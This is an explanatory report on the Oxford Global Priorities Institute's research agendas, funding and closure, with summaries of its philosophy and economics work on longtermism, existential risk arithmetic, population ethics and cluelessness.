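# The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda and what the institute produced

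## The institute, its agenda and its closure

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its staff, at first philosophers and economists and later psychologists too, studied how to use limited money or time to do the most good. The question came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that achieve the most for a given effort, and then give money or choose careers accordingly. Moral philosophers and economists had long worked on parts of the question. GPI's founders wanted a research field, which they named global priorities research, that would cover all of it.

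Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, was the founding director. In the University of Oxford's *New global priorities institute opens*, she said that the good in question should be "impartial and cosmopolitan", so that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. According to the university's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), the funders were Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism, and two private donors, Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria. Open Philanthropy gave a seed grant of £2 million and the private donors pledged another £2 million, according to the entry *Global Priorities Institute* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

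Open Philanthropy's first grant was £2,410,953 over five years, enough for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff and a larger office. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, records a second grant of $3,298,715 in April 2020 on its web page *Global Priorities Institute* (2020). Open Philanthropy later added £2,391,333 over four years, and some time after February 2023 it recommended two more grants, together worth £2,395,000, towards operating costs. At the exchange rates quoted with the grants, the total is about $12.8 million.

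Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves in 2023. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she observed that GPI's economists had so far worked mostly on theory, and proposed more empirical research, a larger network of outside economists, and a move into psychology.

### Terms the agenda takes for granted

GPI's researchers wrote for other academics and used a few technical terms without explaining them. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a one in a thousand chance of saving 50,000 lives has an expected value of 50 lives, so by this measure it is better than a grant that is certain to save 40. The probabilities are often credences, or degrees of belief. Someone who thinks a coup is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5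 that it will happen. When the evidence seems too poor for a single number, some philosophers represent the belief with a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4, and call it an imprecise credence.

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. A population axiology also compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Total utilitarianism has the simplest one, which ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. It implies that adding a happy person makes the world better. Many people doubt this, and much of GPI's work depended on whether they are right.

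Discounting means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. Economists have two quite different reasons for doing so, and a standard formula named after Frank Ramsey keeps them apart:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption. The second term, ηg, reflects that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less. In this term, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later. A small δ has large effects over long periods. At 1% a year, one person's welfare today counts for as much as the equal welfare of about 21,000 people a thousand years from now.

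*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) sets δ, the rate of pure time preference, at zero. This still allows discounting of future money through ηg, the term for consumption growth, but not of future people's wellbeing. Most of what is distinctive in the programme depends on δ being zero.

### Three versions of a plan

The 2020 document, numbered version 2.1 (hereafter "the agenda"), had two public predecessors. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) addressed academics but wrote on behalf of effective altruism, a movement that William MacAskill, a philosopher, had helped to found. They complained that most academics had never heard of it and that many of those who had were hostile. Part of GPI's mission was to win acceptance for the movement's core tenets across academia. Greaves and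 MacAskill listed 18 topics in three areas: which problems to work on, how to choose among means of tackling a given problem, and how far, if at all, anyone has a duty to take part in effective altruism. The topics included animal welfare and longtermism, the view that the differences in value between actions open to us today depend mainly on their effects on the very long-term future.

Fourteen months later, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) replaced the three areas with two parts of eight themes each. Longtermism took up the first half of the document and general problems of prioritisation the second. The mission statement no longer mentioned effective altruism. Animal welfare and the question of how far the duty to do good extends were moved to an appendix of subjects that GPI was leaving alone "for reasons of capacity and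 focus".

They also tightened the definition of longtermism. In 2017 Greaves and MacAskill defined it in terms of what mainly determines the value of our actions, but from 2019 the definition concerns the differences in value between actions. The change matters because long-run effects that all options share, however large, cannot help anyone choose.

At least one topic disappeared from the agenda with little notice. When the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) announced the 2019 version on the EA Forum, a reader objected that it omitted effective altruism's usual framework for ranking problems by their scale, how much attention they already get, and how much progress extra resources would bring. Greaves and MacAskill had asked in 2017 whether that was the right framework to use. The same reader worried that the topic of institutions came last, in section 2.8. Replying to another question in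 the thread, GPI said the order of themes only loosely reflected its priorities.

Greaves and colleagues kept the agenda's framework in the 2020 version but changed some of its contents. A theme on economic indices became one on growth, population and inequality. Forecasting, previously background reading in an appendix, became theme 1.8.

| Part 1: the longtermism paradigm | Part 2: general issues in global prioritisation |
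|---|---|
| 1.1 Articulation and evaluation of longtermism | 2.1 Decision-theoretic issues |
| 1.2 The value of the future of humanity | 2.2 Epistemological issues |
| 1.3 Reducing and mitigating catastrophic risk | 2.3 Optimal timing and discounting |
| 1.4 Other ways of leveraging the size of the future | 2.4 Diversification and hedging |
| 1.5 Intergenerational governance | 2.5 Distributions of cost-effectiveness |
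| 1.6 Economic growth, population growth and inequality | 2.6 Modelling altruism |
| 1.7 Moral uncertainty for longtermists | 2.7 Altruistic coordination |
| 1.8 Forecasting the long-term future | 2.8 Institutions |

Under each theme, Greaves and colleagues sorted their questions by discipline. One question for philosophers, under 1.1, is whether longtermism depends on a disputed population axiology such as total utilitarianism, or holds under a range of plausible ones. The answer matters because if longtermism requires total utilitarianism, anyone who rejects that theory can ignore longtermism.

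In section 1.3 of the agenda, Greaves and colleagues ask economists how to adapt endogenous growth models to weigh the long-run benefits of growth against the catastrophic risks that new technology may bring. These models explain growth by choices made inside the economy, such as spending on research, instead of taking the growth rate as given.

One of the interdisciplinary questions, under 1.8, comes close to testing the whole programme. Our power to influence the world predictably seems to fade with time, because later events wipe out the effects of what we do, while the value at stake seems to grow as civilisation grows. The question is which trend is stronger. Suppose that each century halves the chance that today's action still makes a difference, while the stakes rise by a tenth. Then the distant future adds very little to the action's expected value, however long it lasts. If the stakes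 instead grow faster than influence fades, the distant future accounts for most of the action's expected value.

Part 2 is often more practical. Section 2.4, for example, includes "mission hedging". An environmental charity might buy shares in oil companies so that, if oil becomes unexpectedly profitable, it has more to spend when its work has become harder.

Greaves and colleagues attached two caveats that any fair comparison has to take into account. They were listing broad themes, and the first job within each theme was to find the specific questions that individual papers would answer. They also predicted that longtermism would remain GPI's main focus for "at least the next one to two years", where the 2019 version had said at least two. The agenda stayed in place for four years, about half of which fell outside the period that prediction covered, until the institute replaced it with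 three separate agendas in November 2024.

### How to compare the plan with the output

When it closed, the Global Priorities Institute posted a list of its publications, arranged by discipline and subject. Comparing the list with the agenda shows reasonably well what became of each theme, as long as one does not simply count titles.

The first problem is timing. Christian Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", which weighs fading influence against growing stakes, is on the final list with a publication date of 2023, but Greaves and colleagues had already cited it in 2020 as a 2019 working paper. The same is true of Teruji Thomas's "The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term" and several others. Such papers are not evidence that the agenda steered research. If anything, the influence ran the other way, and staff wrote up as themes what they were already working on. Vivalt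 later said that the 2024 agendas also drew in part on the interests of people GPI had already hired.

Sections 1.2 and 1.5 of the agenda both cite a manuscript by MacAskill, "Human Extinction, Asymmetry, and Option Value", on whether we should keep humanity going so that better-informed successors can decide what to do with the future. Nothing on the final list has that title, though parts of the argument may have gone into other work.

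On the final list, an asterisk marks GPI's employees and a hash sign marks its research affiliates, who held posts elsewhere. Unmarked authors published in GPI's working paper series but did not belong to the institute. The mix varies a great deal by subject. At least one employee wrote or co-wrote 21 of the 27 papers under decision theory and ethics, compared with one of the seven under population and welfare, in economics.

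The asterisk means that an author worked at GPI at some time, not that the paper came out of GPI. Vivalt's "How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?" has an asterisk, but it appeared in 2020, three years before Vivalt became director, and grew out of research that Vivalt had begun in the early 2010s. A paper without an asterisk may still have resulted from contact with GPI. In January 2022, GPI reported that outside authors had contributed eight papers to its series over the past year, and that several were a fairly direct result of contact with GPI, for instance during academic visits.

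The institute had no better measure of its own. In the same update, its staff said that they had no agreed quantitative indicators of progress and relied on crude ones, such as the number of papers published, which ignored a paper's quality and its importance to the mission. They had begun to design something more sophisticated in 2021, but put the work on hold when the research manager resigned. GPI had 15 full-time researchers by the time of the update. The agenda had set economics questions under nearly every theme, but the first two full-time postdoctoral researchers in economics arrived only in autumn 2020, when it came out.

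It is not clear that a good metric was available. In guidance for applicants to one of its fellowships, the Global Priorities Institute said that a paper might do good by directly reaching people who make decisions about money or policy, or by drawing other academics into the subject. Journal prestige matters a great deal for drawing in academics but, in itself, not at all for reaching decision-makers. Counting publications therefore measures at best one of these two effects.

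Sempere (2021), an outsider, tried to value the institute as a whole in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, but put GPI in an appendix of organisations "about whose evaluations I'm less sure". Sempere listed several ways in which philosophical work might matter in practice, from better allocation of large donations to an academic consensus that later changes policy, and took GPI to be aiming mostly at the consensus. Sempere was confused about the value of the papers themselves, though some respected acquaintances thought some of them great, and guessed that the economics was worth more than the philosophy. This evidence is thin because it is one person's quick reading of the institute's annual report and a browse through its publications, done four years before the institute closed, when the economics team was new. It does show that a sympathetic and numerate reader who wanted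 to put a figure on GPI's impact could not find a way to do it.

This report therefore uses a rougher scale with three grades. Staff took up a theme if people employed at GPI wrote substantial papers on its questions, including papers they had started before October 2020. Outsiders mainly took it up if affiliates or unattached authors did most of the relevant work. A theme was hardly taken up if the final list has at most an isolated paper on it. Decision theory (2.1) is a clear case of work by staff, while much of the work on growth and population (1.6) came from affiliates. Under 2.2, by contrast, Greaves and colleagues had asked how far to defer to experts and whether the poor track record of philosophical arguments should make us distrust new ones, but no title in the philosophy sections of the list plainly addresses either question. The grades measure only attention, so a theme can get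 the highest grade even if nobody answered its questions and the agenda prompted none of the papers.

### The end of the institute

On 29 November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute announced its new agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology on the EA Forum. A commenter asked about the broader range of topics and about GPI's finances, citing the grants on Open Philanthropy's website. Vivalt began the reply by announcing a resignation for personal reasons and said that the philosopher Adam Bales would serve as acting director.

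Vivalt conceded that funding was tighter than it had been and that this called for some different decisions at the margin, but disputed the commenter's reading of the grants. Vivalt said that Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, that grants could pay for activities many years ahead, and that the dates on the website did not match when GPI had applied for or received money. Vivalt also denied that a lack of money had led GPI to run its fellowship for doctoral students less often. The programme took up a huge amount of researchers' time and most of the benefit came from a few participants, so Vivalt argued that a less frequent and more selective version would keep most of its value. The commenter apologised and promised a correction.

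GPI closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025. In its closing statement, it reviewed seven years of papers, 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures and a training programme whose alumni had gone on to places such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. It expected "a community of interested researchers" to continue many lines of its research. The statement included no reason for the closure.

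No full public post-mortem by former staff has come to light, including among the EA Forum posts filed under the institute's name. There are two possible explanations for the closure, but the evidence for both is weak. One is money, which is consistent with Vivalt's remark about funding. But Vivalt made that remark while correcting someone who had read too much into the grants, and spoke of adjustments rather than closure.

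The other is friction with the university, by analogy with the Future of Humanity Institute, an older Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival and had shared a building with GPI. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that when that institute closed on 16 April 2024, its staff blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy. Nobody at GPI has publicly given the same reason for GPI's closure.

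## Longtermism: the case GPI made and the objections it published

In themes 1.1 to 1.4 of the agenda, Greaves and colleagues wanted to find a rigorous argument for longtermism and to test how far it depends on values that reasonable people dispute. They also asked whether humanity's future is likely to be good, because longtermists usually conclude that preventing extinction is a priority, and this makes sense only if the lives saved or made possible by preventing it contain more good than bad. They also asked whether some lasting change in civilisation's course, which they called a trajectory change, might be worth more than preventing a catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill supplied the argument for longtermism, and much of the best criticism came from other people at GPI.

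### The case for strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. The final version appeared in 2025, but the figures below are from the 2021 version.

Greaves and MacAskill's main thesis, axiological strong longtermism, is about value. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about a century from now. "Good" means expected good, given what we know when we decide, so a well-judged action that turns out badly is not a counterexample. They don't apply the thesis to every choice, but argue for it in three cases: a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes,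 an individual doing the same, and someone choosing a career.

The argument in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" needs only one option whose far-future benefits greatly exceed the best available near-future benefits. For the near-future comparison, the paper uses insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth for another 10,000 centuries, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. Settling the Solar System raises the figure to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way raises it to 10³⁶, without counting any conscious computers. Even a 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, far more than the other two scenarios could add.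 Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider cautious, and repeat each calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust speculation about space.

A large future supports the argument only if we can affect it predictably, but later events swamp the effects of most actions. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for persistent states, which are conditions of the world that tend to last once they begin. Extinction is one, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is another, if they are right about how long humanity can expect to last. Making the better state more likely therefore has a long-lasting effect.

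Greaves and MacAskill apply the calculation to pandemics, starting from earlier estimates that imply a risk of about 1 in 22,000 that a pandemic will wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. They suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Multiplying that reduction by 10²⁴ future lives and dividing by the cost gives about 200 million expected lives for each $100 spent. They make similar calculations for detecting the remaining large asteroids and for making artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain) safer.

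| Lives gained per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic prevention are less cost-effective than bednets, and only AI safety is more so. The AI figures rest on Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, well below the 1–10% they attribute to experts, and assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. For a reader who gives no credence to space settlement or conscious computers, the case for strong longtermism therefore depends entirely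 on their informed guess about AI.

Greaves and MacAskill return to the AI example when they consider person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. People who hold these views care, as Thornley puts it in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, "about making lives good but not about making good lives". On these views, people who never exist lose nothing by extinction, so preventing it loses most of its long-run value. But an AI takeover, or a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, could leave a huge population living badly, and improving those lives matters on almost any view. Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends heavily on a zero rate of pure time preference, since even a modest positive rate defeats it. They report that moral philosophers almost unanimously accept a zero rate, but in a survey they cite, only 38% of economists with expertise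 in discounting agreed.

Deontic strong longtermism is the further claim that we ought to choose the options that are near-best for the far future. Many moral theories let people favour themselves and their families, or forbid harming some to help others, so the best option is not always obligatory. Greaves and MacAskill reply that when the stakes are very high we ought to choose a near-best option, provided the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the action breaks no serious moral rule. Giving to pandemic prevention instead of bednets meets both conditions.

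In the 2019 GPI working paper *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects that principle about stakes and also raises the non-identity problem. Almost any policy with large long-run effects also changes who is born. If we choose the worse policy, the people who live under it cannot complain that we harmed them, because they would not have existed under the better one. Greaves and MacAskill think this argument proves too much, since it would also undercut the duty to limit climate change.

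Heikkinen (2022) defends a different objection in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge From Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*. On some views, tiny benefits to a great many people never outweigh one person's life, and longtermist spending improves each future person's prospects only slightly. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people sometimes have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, even though each of the others who benefit gains almost nothing. In a footnote they concede that nobody in these examples gives up a chance to save many identified people, whereas someone who chooses to help the far future instead of the near future may. This concession leaves the deontic thesis much less secure than the axiological one.

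### When influence fades

Persistent states last an extremely long time by definition. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines what follows if our influence on them does not. Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health programme that adds about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other makes it more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists in the far future, but only by 2 in 100 trillion, a figure that Tarsney deliberately sets low. Later events can cancel this difference. A civilisation that we save today may perish in another catastrophe, or, had it died out, a new one might have taken its place. Tarsney gives such events a constant probability r per year, so the chance that today's difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the longtermist option is then

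EV = p ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the initial change in probability and v(t) is the value that civilisation produces in year t.

The result depends heavily on how v(t) grows. In a steady-state scenario, humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size and produces some six billion years of healthy life annually. The integral is then pv/r, and the longtermist option wins only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one in 83 million a year. In a cubic-growth scenario, humanity spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. The threshold for r is then much higher, at about 0.000135, or one in 7,400 a year.

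Even that may be too low. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the existential risk over the coming century at one in six, or about 0.0018 a year. If that rate continued indefinitely, the health programme would be the better option even in the space-expansion scenario.

But nobody knows r, and averaging over its possible values favours the longtermist option. With cubic growth, the payoff is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes it about 10,000 times larger. Someone with only a 1% credence that r is as low as a tenth of the threshold should therefore expect the longtermist option to do about 100 times as much good as the health programme. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well for anyone willing to maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world its advantage comes from tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Whether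 to act on such probabilities is the problem of fanaticism, which GPI's decision theorists wrote a good deal about.

### Thorstad's arithmetic of risk

It is natural to think that the higher the risk of extinction, the more valuable it is to reduce it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues the opposite. In the simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

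v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving secures the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, v + v(1−r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The value of eliminating this century's risk does not depend on r. The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%, but eliminating this century's risk adds v in both cases. A higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. The gain, v, is the value of one century of human life, which is large but not astronomical.

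The exact cancellation depends on all centuries being equally valuable. If civilisation grows so that the nth century is worth n times v, the same steps give a gain of fv/r. Eliminating this century's risk then adds 5v if the risk is 20% and 1,000v if it is 0.1%, so pessimism about risk makes reducing it less valuable.

Longtermists can reply that risk will not stay constant. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which risk will fall permanently to a very low level. This restores the case for reducing risk only if the dangerous period ends soon. Suppose risk is 20% a century now and later falls to 0.1%. Eliminating this century's risk adds about 160v if the fall comes after two centuries, but less than 4v if it comes after 20, because humanity would probably not survive until then.

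Thorstad finds the hypothesis poorly supported. Settling other planets, for example, would help against asteroids but much less obviously against hostile AI.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the obvious reply that we only need to give a safe period some credence, not believe in it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that, from the century after next, risk drops to one in a million per century. That possibility alone adds about 1,600v to the value of eliminating this century's 20% risk. In *How to neglect the long term*, another GPI paper, Wilkinson likewise calls the philosopher Richard Chappell's 2023 reply to Thorstad persuasive. The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves longtermists relying on a small chance of a vast future, as Tarsney's analysis did.

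In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" (2024), Thorstad argued that three errors inflate the leading estimates. The first is treating a small cut in cumulative risk, the total over humanity's whole future, as easy to achieve. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years (ten million centuries), risk must average no more than about one in 540,000 per century. The second is ignoring background risk, because preventing a pandemic achieves little if something else is likely to kill us soon afterwards. The third is assuming that population will grow to whatever level the environment can support, when more realistic models project a decline.

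The figures in the table depend heavily on background risk. If each century contains ten billion lives and carries a 20% total risk of extinction, surviving this century secures an expected 50 billion lives instead of 10²⁴. In that case, $100 spent on pandemic prevention adds about 0.000009 lives, less than a two-thousandth of what bednets save. If Greaves and MacAskill are right about how effective AI safety spending is, $100 spent on it would still add 0.05 lives, twice the figure for bednets.

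"The Scope of Longtermism" makes a milder objection. Thorstad accepts that far-future effects may decide some choices, such as whether to fund asteroid tracking, but argues that such choices are rare. The effects of most actions fade quickly. Where they last, the good and bad possibilities are often so hard to predict that they cancel in expectation, and people are often unaware of the options that would help the far future most. Greaves and MacAskill can accept all of this because their claims cover only the most important decisions. The objection is more of a problem for anyone who wants longtermism to guide ordinary policy on schools or hospitals.

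In a May 2025 thread, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, GPI research affiliate Philip Trammell found fault with every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism. Another participant thought it "great" that GPI had employed such a harsh critic of its best-known theory, but saw little point in effective altruists inviting criticism and then ignoring it.

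### If adding happy people does not make the world better

Much of GPI's population ethics concerns the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. This view seems to make extinction desirable, since any long future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones add no value to offset them. In "Do Not Go Gentle" (2021), Andreas Mogensen argued that this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding of the sense in which happy lives are neutral. The outcomes with and without an extra happy person may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A future with many happy lives and some miserable ones then need not be worse than no future.

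Philosophers usually state person-affecting views for cases where we know who will exist, but reducing extinction risk only changes the probability that future people will exist. In "The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term", Teruji Thomas explored several ways to extend these views to uncertain cases. What the views imply about extinction can depend on which extension is used.

In "A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views" (2024), Elliott Thornley argued against both "narrow" and "wide" person-affecting views. The two differ when, for example, a couple can have either a child with a good life or a different child with a better one. Narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require the couple to have the better-off child. Thornley argued that narrow views have unacceptable implications when a further option is added, and that wide views do when the couple makes the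 decision in two stages. If Thornley is right, the main alternative to valuing extra happy lives faces a serious problem, which strengthens the case for preventing extinction.

Tarsney and Thomas proved in "Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds" (2024) that the number of lives can matter even under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. If enough people or animals exist whom our choices cannot affect, in the past or elsewhere in the universe, average utilitarians should rank our options almost as if each extra life were good whenever its welfare exceeded the average of that background population.

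This work leaves open whether the future will be good. In "The Weight of Suffering" (2024), Mogensen used plausible-looking principles to derive the conclusion that no amount of happiness can compensate for some depths of suffering. On that view, a future with trillions of happy people could still be bad. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher outside the institute, argued in a 2024 paper that longtermists who are sufficiently averse to risk may have to favour hastening extinction, because a long and miserable future is worse than none. Greaves and MacAskill had thought that risk aversion strengthened their case, but it does so only if extinction is among the worst outcomes.

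### Catastrophe policy without longtermism

Governments may be able to avoid most of this dispute. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, point out that the longtermist argument would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the benefits to present citizens, already supports much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

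They estimate that a package of measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that would save about 330,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $1.2 million each. American agencies commonly approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life saved. The 0.1-point figure is another informed guess, but this calculation doesn't depend on how many people will live in the distant future.

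Their chapter is in *Essays on Longtermism*, a free 608-page volume that Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad edited for Oxford University Press. It came out in August 2025, just after GPI closed. Its 30 chapters cover whether to accept longtermism, how well we can predict and influence the far future, which priorities follow, and what institutions would have to change. The volume includes critics such as Charlotte Unruh, who argues against a duty to make the future go best.

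In the chapter *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case establishes only a minimal longtermism, on which a few risks are worth reducing at the present margin. Many longtermists hold a more expansive view, that there are many ways to improve the far future, that these matter in nearly every decision, and that they would still matter after society had invested heavily in them. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill had likewise said they were not sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

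Most of the known replies to the volume are informal. Its authors introduced their chapters in *Summary thread* (September 2025) for people considering entering an essay competition about the book. One essayist, in *Longtermism an impracticable attempt to reason our way into*, doubted that public support for protecting future generations could depend on such complicated arguments, and remarked that the public isn't waiting for decision theorists to solve fanaticism before acting.

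### Grades for themes 1.1 to 1.4

Staff came close to answering theme 1.1. They produced a rigorous argument for longtermism, and they and their critics identified most of the assumptions it needs. They took up theme 1.2 more narrowly than the agenda proposed, studying how to weigh suffering against happiness and how to value extra lives. Nothing on GPI's final list appears, from its title, to give an overall estimate of whether humanity's future will be good. Staff also came close to answering the philosophical side of theme 1.3, through Thorstad's papers and the work on person-affecting views.

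In theme 1.4, GPI staff addressed the question for philosophers, how to compare futures of infinite value, in several papers by Hayden Wilkinson and Tarsney. Most of the work on trajectory changes, also part of the theme, came from outsiders. GPI staff contributed a technical report in 2022, in which MacAskill, Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed judging a change by how much better it makes the world, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway. But Ord, who was not on GPI's staff, provided the general framework in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of civilisation over time as a curve, so that the area under it is the value of the whole future. Raising the entire curve by 1% is then worth as much as raising the chance of survival by 1% of its current level.

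MacAskill took the subject furthest at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025). The essays treat the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. If the chance is 80% but a surviving civilisation achieves only 10% of what it could, humanity loses 36 times as much value by falling short of its potential as through the risk of extinction.

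## Cluelessness and decision theory

The case for longtermism relies on multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. In four themes of the agenda, Greaves and colleagues asked how far we should trust that method. Themes 1.8 and 2.1 covered what to believe and do when evidence about distant effects is too thin to support a probability. Theme 2.1 also covered tiny chances of huge benefits and how risk-averse someone trying to do good can reasonably be. Theme 1.7 covered uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Theme 2.2 was about how much weight to give one's own judgement, and philosophical argument in general, when they lead to surprising conclusions.

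### Simple and complex cluelessness

Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child is a different person, who does different things and has different descendants. Over the centuries these effects are far larger than the benefit to the old lady, and nobody can foresee whether they will be good or bad. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people who judge actions by their consequences therefore have no guidance on how to act.

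In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves rejects two quick replies. The effects do not die away like ripples on a pond, because the number of altered lives grows with each generation. They do not cancel out either. If each effect is equally likely to be good or bad, the total behaves like a random walk, whose expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 effects of one unit each, the total is on average about 80 units from zero.

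Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects still cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If we give the two stories equal credence, they make no difference to which act has the higher expected value. This is simple cluelessness, and Greaves thinks it harmless. Her argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which we should give possibilities equal credence when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. A book of unknown colour has a one in two chance of being red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if we list every colour. Greaves concedes that nobody knows how to state the right restriction, but finds it obvious that the principle holds for mirror-image stories like the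 two about the old lady.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons of different kinds on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving away bednets. Saving a child adds to the population at first, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. A larger population may strain resources. Health services funded from abroad may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. None of these considerations is balanced by an equally plausible opposite one, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

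*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply in the same journal, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes, because even trivial choices tend to involve complex cluelessness. Getting up early, for example, may make us more productive, which gives us some reason to expect one set of long-run effects rather than its opposite.

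### Ranges of probability and two charities

One response is to settle on a best guess and maximise expected value as usual. Greaves allows that this may be right in the end. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) calls this response naive, because a precise probability would claim more than the evidence supports. Mogensen instead gives a clueless person imprecise credences, represented by the set of probability functions that the evidence leaves admissible. An option's expected value can then differ from one function to another, so we need another rule for choosing. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every admissible probability function.

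Suppose that an act saves 10 lives now and will later either save or cost another 100. If p is the probability of the good case, the expected number of lives saved is

10 + 100(2p − 1)

If the evidence only narrows p to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the result runs from −10 to +30. Acting is better than abstaining when p is above 0.45 and worse when it is below. Neither option wins across the whole range, so the maximality rule permits both. Other rules give different verdicts:

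| Rule | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if a single alternative beats it on every probability | Both permissible |
| Liberal: an option must be best on at least one probability | Both permissible |
| Conservative: an option must be best on every probability | Neither permissible |
| Supervaluational: settled only where all the probabilities agree | Indeterminate |
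| Worst case: compare the lowest expected values | Abstain, since 0 beats −10 |
| Hurwicz: average the lowest and highest expected values, here equally | Act, since 10 beats 0 |

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children at about $7,500 each, while the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation clearly does more immediate good, but Mogensen argues that long-run effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value on any reasonable probability function. Even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in the risk of extinction could outweigh all other effects, and we do not know whether preventing malaria raises or lowers that risk. Make-A-Wish will therefore have the higher expected value on some admissible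 probability function, so an impartial donor who follows the maximality rule need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

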